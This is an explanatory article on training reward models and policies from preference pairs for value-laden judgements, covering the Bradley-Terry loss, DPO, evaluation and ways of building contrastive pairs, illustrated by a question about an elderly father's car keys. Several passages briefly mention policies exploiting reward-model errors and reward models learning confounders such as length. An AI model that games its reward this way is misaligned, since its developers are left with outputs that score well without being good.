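# Training reward models on preference pairs for value-laden judgements

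## How a reward model learns from pairs of responses

A reward model is a language model that maps a prompt and a response to a single number, the score. Developers train it on preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The annotator is usually a paid worker but can be another model, called an AI labeller. Developers then use the scores to train a second language model, the policy, which users talk to. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) divides it into four steps: annotators rank outputs by some criterion, developers merge the rankings where several people judged the same output, they fit a reward model to the result, and they fine-tune the policy so that its outputs score higher.

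The statistical method behind reward models dates to 1952, when Bradley and Terry published a way to estimate the strength of each item from paired comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. About an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which nobody had a workable reward function. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used the method to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from its 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang,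 Wu and colleagues, 2022) then extended the method to written instructions of all kinds, producing the InstructGPT models. Annotators have much more to disagree about when they judge responses to the things people type into a general assistant than when they judge a backflip.

Suppose a user writes that her 84-year-old father has become forgetful but still drives, and asks whether she should take away his car keys. The safety-first response advises her to take the keys now, arrange lifts for him and have a doctor see him before he drives again, because waiting would put other people on the road at risk. The autonomy-first response advises her to talk to him first, propose a driving assessment and give him a say in what happens next, because he would lose much of his independence without the car. Both responses are clear, accurate and kind, and they are about equally long.

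If one response had misdescribed how a driving assessment works, that would be a factual error, and annotators who knew the facts would mostly mark it down. If it had rambled, that would be a lack of skill. Here two annotators can agree on every sentence in both responses, and even on the odds of an accident, and still choose differently, because one gives more weight to the father's independence and the other to the people he might hit. A judgement is value-laden when it depends on what the person making it thinks is right or important. Value-laden and factual judgements can't be fully separated, since a belief about how dangerous forgetful drivers are is factual but will also sway the choice. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer. His examples are mostly matters of taste, such as which of two poems about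 a goldfish is better, whereas somebody may get hurt depending on what happens with the father's car keys.

### From two scores to a loss

Stiennon and colleagues built their reward model from a language model they had already fine-tuned to write summaries. They added one new layer, a linear "head" with random starting weights, that outputs a single number. In the usual implementation, which Lambert describes in *Lecture 2*, the head takes as input the model's internal state at the last token of the response, after the model has processed the whole text. The model runs once on the prompt with the safety-first response and once on the prompt with the autonomy-first response. Neither run has access to the other response, so the two are compared only afterwards, using their scores.

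Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model is the assumption that the probability of an annotator preferring $A$ to $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. If the safety-first response scores 1.2 and the autonomy-first response scores 0.2, the difference is 1.0. Since $\sigma(1.0)$ is about 0.73, the model predicts a 73% chance that an annotator will choose the safety-first response.

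Now the annotator's actual choice comes in. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss on this pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the annotator chose the safety-first response, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. If she chose the autonomy-first response, to which the model had given a probability of 0.27, the loss is 1.31. Two equal scores would give a loss of 0.69 whichever response she chose. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, which raises the score of the chosen response relative to the other. The strength of this adjustment is one minus the probability the model had given to the chosen response, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so a label the model confidently predicted changes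 it much less than one it had given a low probability.

Developers repeat this over tens of thousands of pairs or more, typically in a single pass because, as Lambert notes, further passes tend to overfit. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a label on the car keys pair also shifts the scores of responses to other questions, such as one about a diabetic grandmother who wants cake. Without this spillover, a reward model would be useless on new prompts, but it also means that exactly what the model learned from the first pair matters for how it scores other responses.

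Lambert calls the logistic formula a useful approximation, not a law of nature. Christiano and colleagues modified it by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the better option is obvious. This caps the predicted probability of either choice at 0.95. The loss that Stiennon and colleagues used for text has no such term.

### Only differences count

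Add 100 to both scores. The responses now stand at 101.2 and 100.2, the difference is still 1.0, the probability is still 0.73, and the loss has not changed. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the general proof, which is one line long: for any quantity $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone,

$$\big(r(x,A) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,B) + c(x)\big) = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$$

Since $c(x)$ may differ from prompt to prompt, the labels don't determine how a response about car keys compares with a response about tax returns, or whether either is any good. A score of 1.2 could belong to the better of two excellent responses or the better of two terrible ones. The loss does constrain how far apart the scores of two responses to the same prompt should be, because doubling both scores would raise the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.88.

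Developers set the zero point of a reward model's scores by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open language model, shows how little the raw level of a score means. It reports the scores that one reward model, from the open Skywork-Reward-V2 family, gave to responses in several public preference datasets. In a dataset of votes from a public chatbot-comparison site, the rejected responses averaged 12.08. In HH-RLHF, an older set of dialogues gathered to train a helpful and harmless assistant, the chosen responses averaged −4.23. *Rufus-Air* warns against ranking the datasets by these numbers, because Bradley-Terry scores have no shared zero.

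Annotators' comparisons don't fix the zero point of a reward model's scores. This is mostly harmless, because policy training also compares responses to the same prompt, but the zero point can still affect training. The *Rufus-Air* run penalises over-long responses only when their raw score is positive, so the arbitrary zero point helps determine which responses are penalised.

### Why pairs, and what a label leaves out

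Developers mostly train reward models on rankings and use ratings, such as marks out of ten, as a supplement. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give than scores "in some domains", and just as useful for learning what they wanted. Zhao's explanation is that a rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be sure which of two is safer. Comparing responses is also easier than writing a good one. Someone who could not compose good advice on the car keys can often recognise it, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats this gap between judging and writing as one of the core reasons preference data works at all.

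These arguments are strongest for questions of fact and skill. In the car keys example, the annotator has to weigh the father's independence against other people's safety. That is difficult whether they score each response on a scale or compare two responses, and a comparison records only which response they chose.

Two things drop out of the record. One is strength. Annotation forms often offer graded answers, from "A much better" to "B much better", on five points with a tie in the middle or on eight points with no tie allowed. Lambert notes that developers commonly collapse these to a binary label before training. An annotator who wavered for a minute and one who was certain at once then leave the same trace. Meta tried to keep the strength when it trained its Llama 2 model, by subtracting a margin inside the loss:

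$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

With a strong preference coded as $m = 3$, the loss for the gap of 1.0 between the two car-key responses rises from 0.31 to 2.13, so training pushes the scores apart for longer. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because, as Lambert notes, the team saw diminishing improvements from it at scale.

The label also leaves out the annotator's reason, which is the more serious omission for value-laden pairs. She may have picked the safety-first response because she puts third parties first, because she liked the mention of a doctor or the firmer tone, or because she had known a driver like this one. The dataset entry is the same in each case, containing only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. Zhao gives the example of two answers to a medical question, one cautious and one short but missing a caveat. The label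 shows that the cautious answer won, but not how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or what she would make of two longer answers. The reward model has to infer a reason from many such pairs, and it can lower its loss by using any feature that regularly accompanies the chosen responses.

Christiano and colleagues let annotators say that they could not compare two clips, an option that later forms often lack. Annotators could also choose one clip or declare the two equally good. The researchers trained on equal pairs with the probability split evenly between the clips, and discarded incomparable pairs. Discarding them does little harm when the clips show one second of a robot moving. In the car keys example, however, "I cannot put these on one scale" may be an annotator's most considered answer, and discarding the pair leaves that answer out of the training data.

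### From the score to the policy

Once the reward model exists, its developers freeze it and train the policy to produce responses that it scores highly. Left to itself, this would drive the policy towards odd text that happens to score well. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the policy as it stood before this stage:

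$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The penalty is optional in practice. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) include it in their general objective in *Where and What to Reward?* but set $\beta$ to zero in their experiments.

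Zhao derives an exact solution to the objective, which real training only approximates. The best policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reference model was equally likely to write either of the two car-key responses. With $\beta = 1$, the score gap of 1.0 makes the safety-first response 2.7 times as likely as the other, which is again 73 to 27. With $\beta = 0.5$ the ratio is 7.4, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 22,000. So a reward model that correctly predicts that 27 annotators in 100 would choose the autonomy-first response can yield a policy that practically never writes it, because the objective favours high scores and, when $\beta$ is small, even a small score gap greatly changes the probabilities.

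Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023, read the exact solution backwards. If every reward has a best policy, then every policy is the best one for some reward, and one can solve for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor, which is impractical to compute because it sums over all possible responses. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the difference between two responses, just as the constant $c(x)$ did. The remaining terms go into the Bradley-Terry loss, and training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. The reward now follows from the policy's own probabilities.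 With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy predicts the 73% from above only after multiplying the reference model's odds of the safety-first response by about 22,000.

DPO uses the same preference labels but doesn't train a separate reward model, so *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* applies almost all of its analysis of annotators' contributions to DPO too. DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas a separate reward model can score any response the policy generates during training. *Rufus-Air* uses a reward model for that reason.

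### Testing a reward model

Developers usually test a reward model by measuring its pairwise accuracy. They hold back some labelled pairs from training, score both responses in each, and count how often the chosen one gets the higher score. Random guessing yields 50%. Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gap, so a chosen response that scores 1.2 against 0.2 counts the same as one that scores 0.21 against 0.20.

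The highest accuracy a reward model can reach in predicting people's preferences is well below 100%, because people disagree with one another. In the summarisation project, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time, even though the annotators had detailed instructions and regular feedback and the task left fairly little room for differences in values.

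Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested how much a reward model's accuracy reveals about the quality of its labels. They took four public preference datasets, swapped chosen and rejected in a random share of the training pairs, and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They conclude that performance holds up until 30 to 40% of the labels are wrong. With 30% of labels flipped, most models kept over 90% of their best accuracy, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF kept only 79%. If its best accuracy were 70%, that would leave 55%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A more instructive result is that the predicted probabilities drifted towards 0.5 as the noise grew, even where accuracy barely changed. A model can therefore keep ranking pairs correctly while its scores lose most of their spread, which accuracy doesn't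 measure.

Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because developers ultimately want a good policy and the reward model is only a means to it. A further problem with value-laden pairs is that accuracy measures agreement with the people who labelled them. If the annotator of the held-out car keys pair preferred the safety-first response, a reward model that scores that response higher gets the pair right. The same scores would have counted as an error if a different annotator had preferred the other response.

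### Where preference-trained reward models are still used

For a growing share of tasks, developers no longer need a learned score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes three current sources of reward: human preferences; automatic checks against a known solution, mainly in mathematics and coding; and rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model applies one by one. Yin and colleagues report that RLHF is now used mainly for open-ended conversation, where no reference answer exists.

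They also tested whether a learned reward is still needed there. Starting from one small base model, they kept the optimiser and the number of training prompts fixed and varied the prompts and the source of reward. On mathematics and code, these changes made little difference. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversational quality, models trained with an automatic checker won 30 to 35% of comparisons, while a model trained on chat prompts with a preference-trained reward model won 61%. The judge was a language model, so the result shows that a learned reward leads to responses that such a judge rates more highly. The test did not directly measure whether it improves advice about, for example, an ageing parent.

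Rubrics are a closer alternative to reward models, because they too can be used where there is no answer to look up. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) compared its rubric method with a Skywork reward model on three general benchmarks of pairwise judgement. The reward model scored higher on average, 90.3 to 87.2. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, it scored lower on precise instruction following, 64.1 to 81.9, but much higher on safety, 96.7 to 72.4. The paper attributes the lead on safety to a preference dataset collected specifically for safety, which suggests that the advantage comes from the data at least as much as from the method.

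*Rufus-Air* describes a model built in 2026 whose reasoning, coding and search stages were rewarded by automatic checks and a model judge. The preference-trained reward model was used last, partly to give the policy less time to exploit its errors. It scored what the earlier stages did not evaluate, which was whether the final response was concise, helpful and harmless. This stage raised the model's win rate in creative writing on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%. The developers collected no preference labels for it. They took prompts from HH-RLHF without using its labels, and scored the responses with only the Skywork reward model. Anything this stage taught the model about an old man's say and other people's safety therefore came from the preference pairs used to train Skywork.

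## Building pairs that differ in the value at issue

The two car-key responses are equally clear and kind, and about the same length. Few real preference pairs are so closely matched. Suppose the autonomy-first response is instead 300 words long, opens with sympathy for the daughter and offers her a way to start the conversation, while the safety-first response is a brisk 120 words. If an annotator prefers the autonomy-first response, the label doesn't record whether they chose it because it gives the father a say, because it is longer or because it is warmer.

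Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this problem "attribution ambiguity" in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*. A confounder is a difference that goes along with the value at issue and that a model can learn in its place.

More pairs of the same kind don't help. Take a toy reward model that scores a response on only two features, whether it respects the father's autonomy ($a$, either 0 or 1) and whether it is long ($l$, either 0 or 1):

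$$r = w_a\,a + w_l\,l$$

If every chosen response in the data has both features and every rejected response has neither, the score difference is always $w_a + w_l$. A model with $w_a = 1$ and $w_l = 0$ gives each label a probability of 0.73, and so does a model with $w_a = 0$ and $w_l = 1$, so the two have the same loss however many pairs there are. Their predictions differ only on a new kind of pair, such as one in which a short response respects the father's autonomy and a long one overrides it. On that pair, the first model gives the short response a 73% chance of being preferred, and the second gives it 27%.

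Developers can match the length of the two responses in each pair, or they can vary it so that the longer response is rejected as often as it is chosen. Either way, a model can't lower its loss by rewarding length. A pair whose responses differ mainly in one known respect is called a contrastive pair. Real responses differ in more respects than anyone can list, though, and different ways of obtaining pairs control for different ones.

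### Sampling from one model or from several

The simplest method is to sample two responses to the same prompt from one model. Vocabulary, formatting habits and level of ability are then the same for both, but nothing makes the responses differ in the value at issue. A model that usually recommends a driving assessment will probably recommend one both times, so the annotator will have to choose between two phrasings of the same recommendation.

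Drawing many more samples makes it more likely that some will take the other side. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) drew up to 400 responses per prompt. At that scale no one reads them all, so a reward model scores them and the scores determine which two become the pair. If that reward model favours long responses, the chosen responses will tend to be long, and the policy or reward model trained on the new pairs will inherit the bias.

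Using responses from several models gives more variety. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, took responses from 17 open models, including the one they went on to train. They got the best results when each pair combined a response from that model with one from another. These pairs beat pairs drawn only from other models by 1.38 points on average, and pairs drawn only from the trained model by 2.56. Different models are also more likely to give different answers about the car keys. But their responses also differ in length, layout and competence, and these differences become confounders if one model writes most of the autonomy-first responses.

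In a follow-up experiment, He and colleagues kept the half-and-half mix but took all the chosen responses from the model in training and all the rejected ones from other models. The average score over three benchmarks fell from 29.39 to 23.37, and to 15.88 when they swapped the sources. They suspect that the model learned to recognise the source instead of the quality. They also give a second explanation for the larger drop: when all the rejected responses are the model's own, DPO keeps lowering the probability of everything the model would normally write. The experiment therefore doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of using the source as a shortcut, but it is a good reason to balance sources between the chosen and rejected responses. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study of safety training in which naively mixing several models' responses raised the success rate of attacks from 12% to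 51%.

### Rewriting one response

Developers can create a pair by having a language model change a single attribute of a response, rather than waiting to find a suitable one. The original and the edited version, which has more or less of that attribute, form a counterfactual pair. Developers can also use such pairs to correct a reward model that has already been trained.

Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, did this with comments from 680 communities on Reddit. They used 19 attributes. Nine concern style, such as politeness and sarcasm, and ten come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values. That list includes self-direction and security, which are close to the two sides of the car keys example. For each attribute, a large model (Llama 3 405B) rewrote 100 comments per community at five levels of intensity. If $y_{a,l}$ is the version of comment $y$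 with attribute $a$ at level $l$, the rewrite should satisfy three conditions:

$$s(y_{a,l}) \approx s(y), \qquad A_a(y_{a,l}) \approx l, \qquad A_k(y_{a,l}) \approx A_k(y)\ \text{ for every other attribute } k$$

Here $s$ is the core message and $A$ is the intensity of an attribute. Each rewrite moves the chosen attribute to the requested level and keeps the message and everything else the same. Five versions of a comment make ten pairs, which gives 680,000 pairs per attribute. The version written at the higher level counts as chosen, so the pairs need no annotators. Li and colleagues trained a small reward model on each attribute's pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss. On held-out rewrites, these models scored the higher-level version above the other at least 98.4% of the time.

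That accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test pairs came from the same generator and a model that had learned a side effect of the rewriting would score just as well. The printed example, a comment rewritten for supportiveness, on its own confounds support with length and excitement. The neutral version has 18 words and reads like a note, while the most supportive one has 49 words, including "omg", with capital letters and two exclamation marks.

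Using all five versions balances length better, even though the rewriting did not hold it constant. From least to most supportive, they have 57, 36, 18, 24 and 49 words, because the hostile version is long as well. The more supportive text is longer in only four of the ten possible pairs, so a model can't do well on this comment by counting words. This may not hold for other attributes and comments, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly validate the attribute dimensions with human annotators. Wang and colleagues cite a similar shortfall for CLAIR, a 2025 method that edits a response as little as possible, where the intended and actual differences overlapped by only 43%.

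Values are also harder to vary in isolation than style. A model can make a comment more formal without changing its message, but in the car keys example the value changes the message itself. If the rewrite must keep the advice to take the keys now, it can only express "more autonomy" by breaking the news more gently or explaining the reasons to the father, and the pair will teach the reward model a manner of speaking. If the rewrite may change the advice, it will also change the practical steps, the risks it mentions and probably the length.

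Li and colleagues used the attributes to predict which of two Reddit comments got more votes. Across 45 communities, a model without the attributes was right 83.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 84.4% with only the ten values added, 84.5% with only the nine style attributes, and 84.9% with all of them. The gain is small, and Reddit votes also depend on how funny a comment is. But the value attributes did carry some information about people's choices that the model had not extracted from the text.

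### Starting from a person's survey answers

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) starts with what people have said about their values and builds responses to fit. Normally, annotators choose between two responses first, and researchers then guess at the values behind the choice. PLURAL uses the Integrated Values Survey, which holds answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries, most of them from nationally representative samples of over a thousand.

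The researchers first separated values from facts and habits. They kept 41 of 59 groups of survey questions, those that concern how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing. They dropped questions such as whether elections are fair or how often someone attends religious services. Two of the researchers had sorted the questions independently and agreed on 79.7%, so this step took some judgement.

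For each respondent and each group of questions, a language model was then given the person's answers and demographic details. It wrote five everyday dilemmas, each with a preferred response that follows from the answers and a dispreferred one that goes against them. The instructions required both responses to take a side and argue from values. A second prompt, the same for both responses, expanded each one into a full reply. The released version covers 100 people in each of 20 countries, with about 500,000 pairs by the paper's count.

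Unlike the other methods, this one ensures that a text's length or warmth can't have swayed the respondent, because she never saw either text. Both responses also argue for a position, which avoids pairing a good answer with a feeble one. But the reward model or policy learns from the texts, so it can still pick up any feature that the generator happened to give the preferred side. In one printed example, an Indian rice farmer asks whether to switch to a crop that needs less water. The preferred response, which favours switching, is about twice as long as the other and much warmer, and appeals to what would make his ancestors proud. In the other example printed in full, about a strike, the preferred response is again longer. Two examples are too few to establish a pattern across half a million pairs, but they show that the preferred text can differ from the other in length or warmth even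 when neither feature affected the label.

The method also relies on the generator to infer what a person would want in a situation the survey never mentioned. The survey asks which qualities children should learn, with independence and obedience among the options. A respondent who chose independence might side with the 84-year-old father, or she might think that independence is good to teach a child but doesn't justify driving with a failing memory. Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 random pairs by hand and found 98% faithful to the survey answers, but nobody asked the respondents whether they would have chosen the same way.

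Training on the pairs did steer models towards a country's values. The researchers trained a separate policy by DPO for each of five countries and compared its behaviour with the country's profile in GLOBE, an older study of cultural differences that surveyed managers. The average error fell by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Synthetic pairs built from invented Indian personas cut the error by only 7.0%, while an equally large sample of the survey-based pairs cut it by 18.1%, so the survey answers contributed something the generator did not supply alone. People in India, Brazil and Japan judged the new policies' responses more typical of their country's values than the original model's 66% of the time, although the result for Brazil alone was not statistically significant. The policies were still much more alike than the countries, reproducing only 18% of the distance between the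 national profiles. That share rose to 30% when the researchers dropped the dispreferred responses and trained the model for two passes to imitate the preferred ones.

### How far apart the two responses should be

With several candidate responses, developers have to choose which two to pair. Most research on this choice looks at the gap in overall quality between the two, as scored by a model.

In experiments by He and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter model marked responses from 0 to 9. They then used DPO to train policies on pairs with a gap of 1 mark, of 2 or 3 marks, and of 4 or more. Policies trained on the middle group did best, beating those trained on small gaps by 1.29 points on average and those trained on large gaps by 5.42. They attribute this to small gaps being noisy and large ones too easy. The chosen response's mark mattered more than the gap. Training on pairs whose chosen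 response had at least 8 marks beat training on pairs where it had 6 or fewer by 9.35 points. When they added their recommendations to a training set one at a time, selecting for a moderate gap contributed 0.45 points and selecting for high marks another 1.36.

Xiao and colleagues measured the gap differently. They drew 200 responses per prompt from a single model, scored them with a reward model, and picked seven: the best, the worst, the one nearest the mean, and those nearest to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven responses can be paired in 21 ways, and they trained a policy on each pairing for each of four starting models, 84 in all. The usual practice of pairing the best response with the worst was not the best choice with large samples, and it tended to do worse as they drew more. The most reliable pairing was a response two standard deviations above the mean with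 one two standard deviations below it. One Llama model trained on these pairs had a length-adjusted win rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2, about three points higher than with the usual practice. When the pairs were instead made of responses two and one standard deviations above the mean, the win rate was only 34.63%.

In both experiments, the widest available gap did worse than a somewhat narrower one. Four standard deviations may seem wider than the moderate gap He and colleagues recommend, but the two aren't directly comparable, because one is measured by the spread among a single model's responses and the other on a scale that has to cover 17 models. Xiao and colleagues found that best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy, which they take as a sign of overfitting.

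Both groups trained policies with DPO and tested them on general ability, so neither result shows which gap is best for training a reward model or teaching a value. The size of the gap also doesn't show what caused it. If the autonomy-first response gets 9 marks and the safety-first response gets 7, the pair has the recommended gap and a strong chosen response, but the two-mark difference may come only from the autonomy-first response's greater length and sympathetic opening.

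Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide the largest body of evidence on reward models themselves in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. To train the model family that *Rufus-Air* used, they gathered 40 million existing pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people checked labels using search engines and other tools, and language models labelled further pairs using similar human-checked pairs as examples. After each round, the researchers collected more pairs like those their current reward model got wrong. In the second stage, models sorted the remaining millions of pairs without human help.

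Adding 12 million unsorted pairs did not improve on the initial reward model, whereas sorted pairs kept improving it. Sorting by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and sorting by people raised it by 2.3. Part of the benefit was that style misled the model less. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can judge content when the presentation varies. On the hardest of its three style conditions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.5%, while its predecessor of the same size scored 49.3%. RM-Bench can measure this because it treats one response in each pair as correct, which is not possible in the car keys example.

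### Selecting pairs by a stated criterion

Wang and colleagues start from a criterion, written as a sentence such as "cite primary sources", and look for pairs that differ on it. The criterion could also be "respects the father's autonomy". The wording of a criterion matters a good deal, but the procedure is the same for any wording.

A language model first writes prompts to which the criterion is relevant, usually ten per criterion. Several models then produce 20 responses to each prompt. Two judges, both DeepSeek-V3.2 with different instructions, score every response from 1 to 10. Judge A sees the criterion and scores how well the response meets it, while Judge B scores overall quality without seeing the criterion. Each judge scores a response three times, and the median counts.

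The next step, which Wang and colleagues call the Empirical Activation Test, decides whether a prompt is worth keeping. Responses that score above 7 with judge A count as meeting the criterion, those below 7 count as violating it, and those at exactly 7 drop out. Each group needs at least two responses. The test then compares the two groups' scores from judge B, using a standard measure of effect size, Cohen's $d$:

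$$d = \frac{\bar{s}^{B}_{\text{meet}} - \bar{s}^{B}_{\text{violate}}}{s_p}$$

The numerator is the difference between the groups' average scores, and $s_p$ is the pooled standard deviation within the groups. If judge B gives 8, 9, 8 and 7 to four responses that respect the father's autonomy, and 7, 6, 8 and 7 to four that don't, the averages are 8 and 7, the pooled standard deviation is 0.82, and $d$ is 1.22. The prompt stays if $d$ is between 0.5 and 2.0. Below that range, meeting the criterion has little effect on overall quality or lowers it. Above it, the difference is usually either trivial, as when one group is in the wrong language, or an artefact of too few distinct scores.

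A prompt can pass this test and still yield bad pairs, so the last step examines each pair. Call the difference between the two responses' scores from judge A gap A, and the difference in their scores from judge B gap B. The attribution ratio is

$$AR = \frac{\text{gap A}}{\max(\text{gap A},\ \text{gap B})}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Take a pair in which the autonomy-first response gets 9 from judge A and the safety-first response gets 4, while judge B gives them 8 and 6. The gaps are 5 and 2, and the ratio is 5/5, or 1, so the pair stays. In another pair the gaps are 3 and 6. The ratio is 3/6, or 0.5, which is below the threshold of 0.6, so the pair goes. The idea is that a big difference in overall quality alongside a smaller one on the criterion must owe a lot to something else.

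Both gaps must also be positive, gap B must be between 1 and 5, and judge B must give the chosen response at least 6. (The pair with gaps of 3 and 6 therefore fails on gap B as well as on the ratio, whereas a pair with gaps of 2 and 4 would fail only on the ratio.) The remaining pairs are ranked by the ratio multiplied by gap B, which equals the smaller of the two gaps. The top-ranked pairs are therefore those in which both judges' scores differ widely in the same direction.

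With 20,000 pairs made this way, Wang and colleagues trained policies by DPO and compared them with policies trained on 35,000 human-labelled pairs from the public dataset HelpSteer3. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the results were:

| Test | Before training | 35,000 human pairs | 20,000 synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict (following instructions) | 82.26 | 84.47 | 86.32 |
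| IFBench, strict (harder instructions) | 25.67 | 32.33 | 35.00 |
| AlpacaEval (conversation) | 57.00 | 66.51 | 68.59 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 59.00 | 58.96 | 74.53 |

Training on the synthetic pairs gives higher scores everywhere, but outside creative writing the gain is only about two or three points, and each figure comes from a single training run. The synthetic pairs also aren't independent of the human labels, because Wang and colleagues extracted their general criteria from the same 35,000 HelpSteer3 pairs. The legal results avoid that objection because the criteria there were Chinese statutes. Training on about 6,000 legal pairs raised the model's score on a test of legal practice from 41.29 to 47.89.

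The effect of the selection method is clearer when all the pairs come from the same pool of responses. On that legal test, the full method scored 47.89, compared with 44.10 when judge A alone selected the pairs, 42.49 when judge B alone did, and 33.39 when pairs were chosen at random, so using both judges helped. Removing the attribution ratio and then the activation test from the full method lowered the legal score only slightly, to 46.21, but lowered the IFBench score from 35.00 to 28.67.

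All of these experiments trained policies directly. The pairs have the format a reward model needs, but Wang and colleagues did not train one, so whether a reward model would learn the criterion from them more cleanly than the policies did is untested.

A ratio of 1 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only that gap A is at least as large as gap B, not that the criterion caused gap B. In the pair with gaps of 5 and 2, judge B may have ignored the father's autonomy and given the two extra points for length and warmth. One of the printed examples, with gaps of 4 and 1, concerns a request for different ways to say "thank you for your help". The chosen answer is more varied, as the criterion requires, but it also offers about twice as many phrases as the rejected one. Both judges are also the same model, so a bias toward long answers could raise both scores. Wang and colleagues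 had three other models rescore 50 pairs in the role of judge B and got similar rankings, but they say this does not establish independence.

### What happens to the contested pairs

The rule that both gaps must be positive removes every pair in which the response that meets the criterion is worse overall. Wang and colleagues call such pairs "paradoxical". Removing them makes sense for criteria like citing sources or applying the right statute, because a response that meets the criterion but is otherwise worse is a poor model to imitate. But when the criterion is a contested value, these pairs show what is lost by following it. A response that gives the father a full say may well be less decisive and less useful to a worried daughter. A value-laden label would settle whether his say is worth that loss, but the method discards the pair before anyone can label it.

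Earlier steps have already removed some of these cases. The instructions for writing general prompts ask for questions that get a weak answer if the criterion is ignored, and the car keys question is not one of them. The activation test then requires judge B to prefer the responses that meet the criterion. Suppose every response to the car keys prompt leans towards either autonomy or safety. If judge B slightly favours safety, $d$ is negative for the autonomy criterion and the prompt drops out. For a criterion about protecting other road users, the same responses give a positive $d$, and the prompt may stay. Judge B's unstated preference therefore determines which of the two opposed values gets training data.

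Judge B should be neutral between two responses that are equally good apart from the value. If it is, gap B is zero for a perfectly matched pair, and the minimum of 1 excludes that pair. A pair can pass only if the autonomy-first response is also better in some other way, such as being clearer or more detailed. On a contested value, a method designed to reduce confounding can therefore end up selecting confounded pairs. This is an inference from the rules, not an experimental result. Wang and colleagues state that conflicts between independent objectives remain unresolved.

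Filters on the size of the gap have a similar effect. He and colleagues recommend a gap of 2 or 3, but a model that marks the two original car-key responses for overall quality would probably put them at most one mark apart, so the filter would drop the pair. Xiao and colleagues' method keeps the prompt, because it measures the gap relative to the spread of responses to each prompt and so always finds a pair. But it uses the reward model's scores to decide which response is the chosen one. If the reward model favours safety, that preference enters the new data, where it looks like any other difference in quality.

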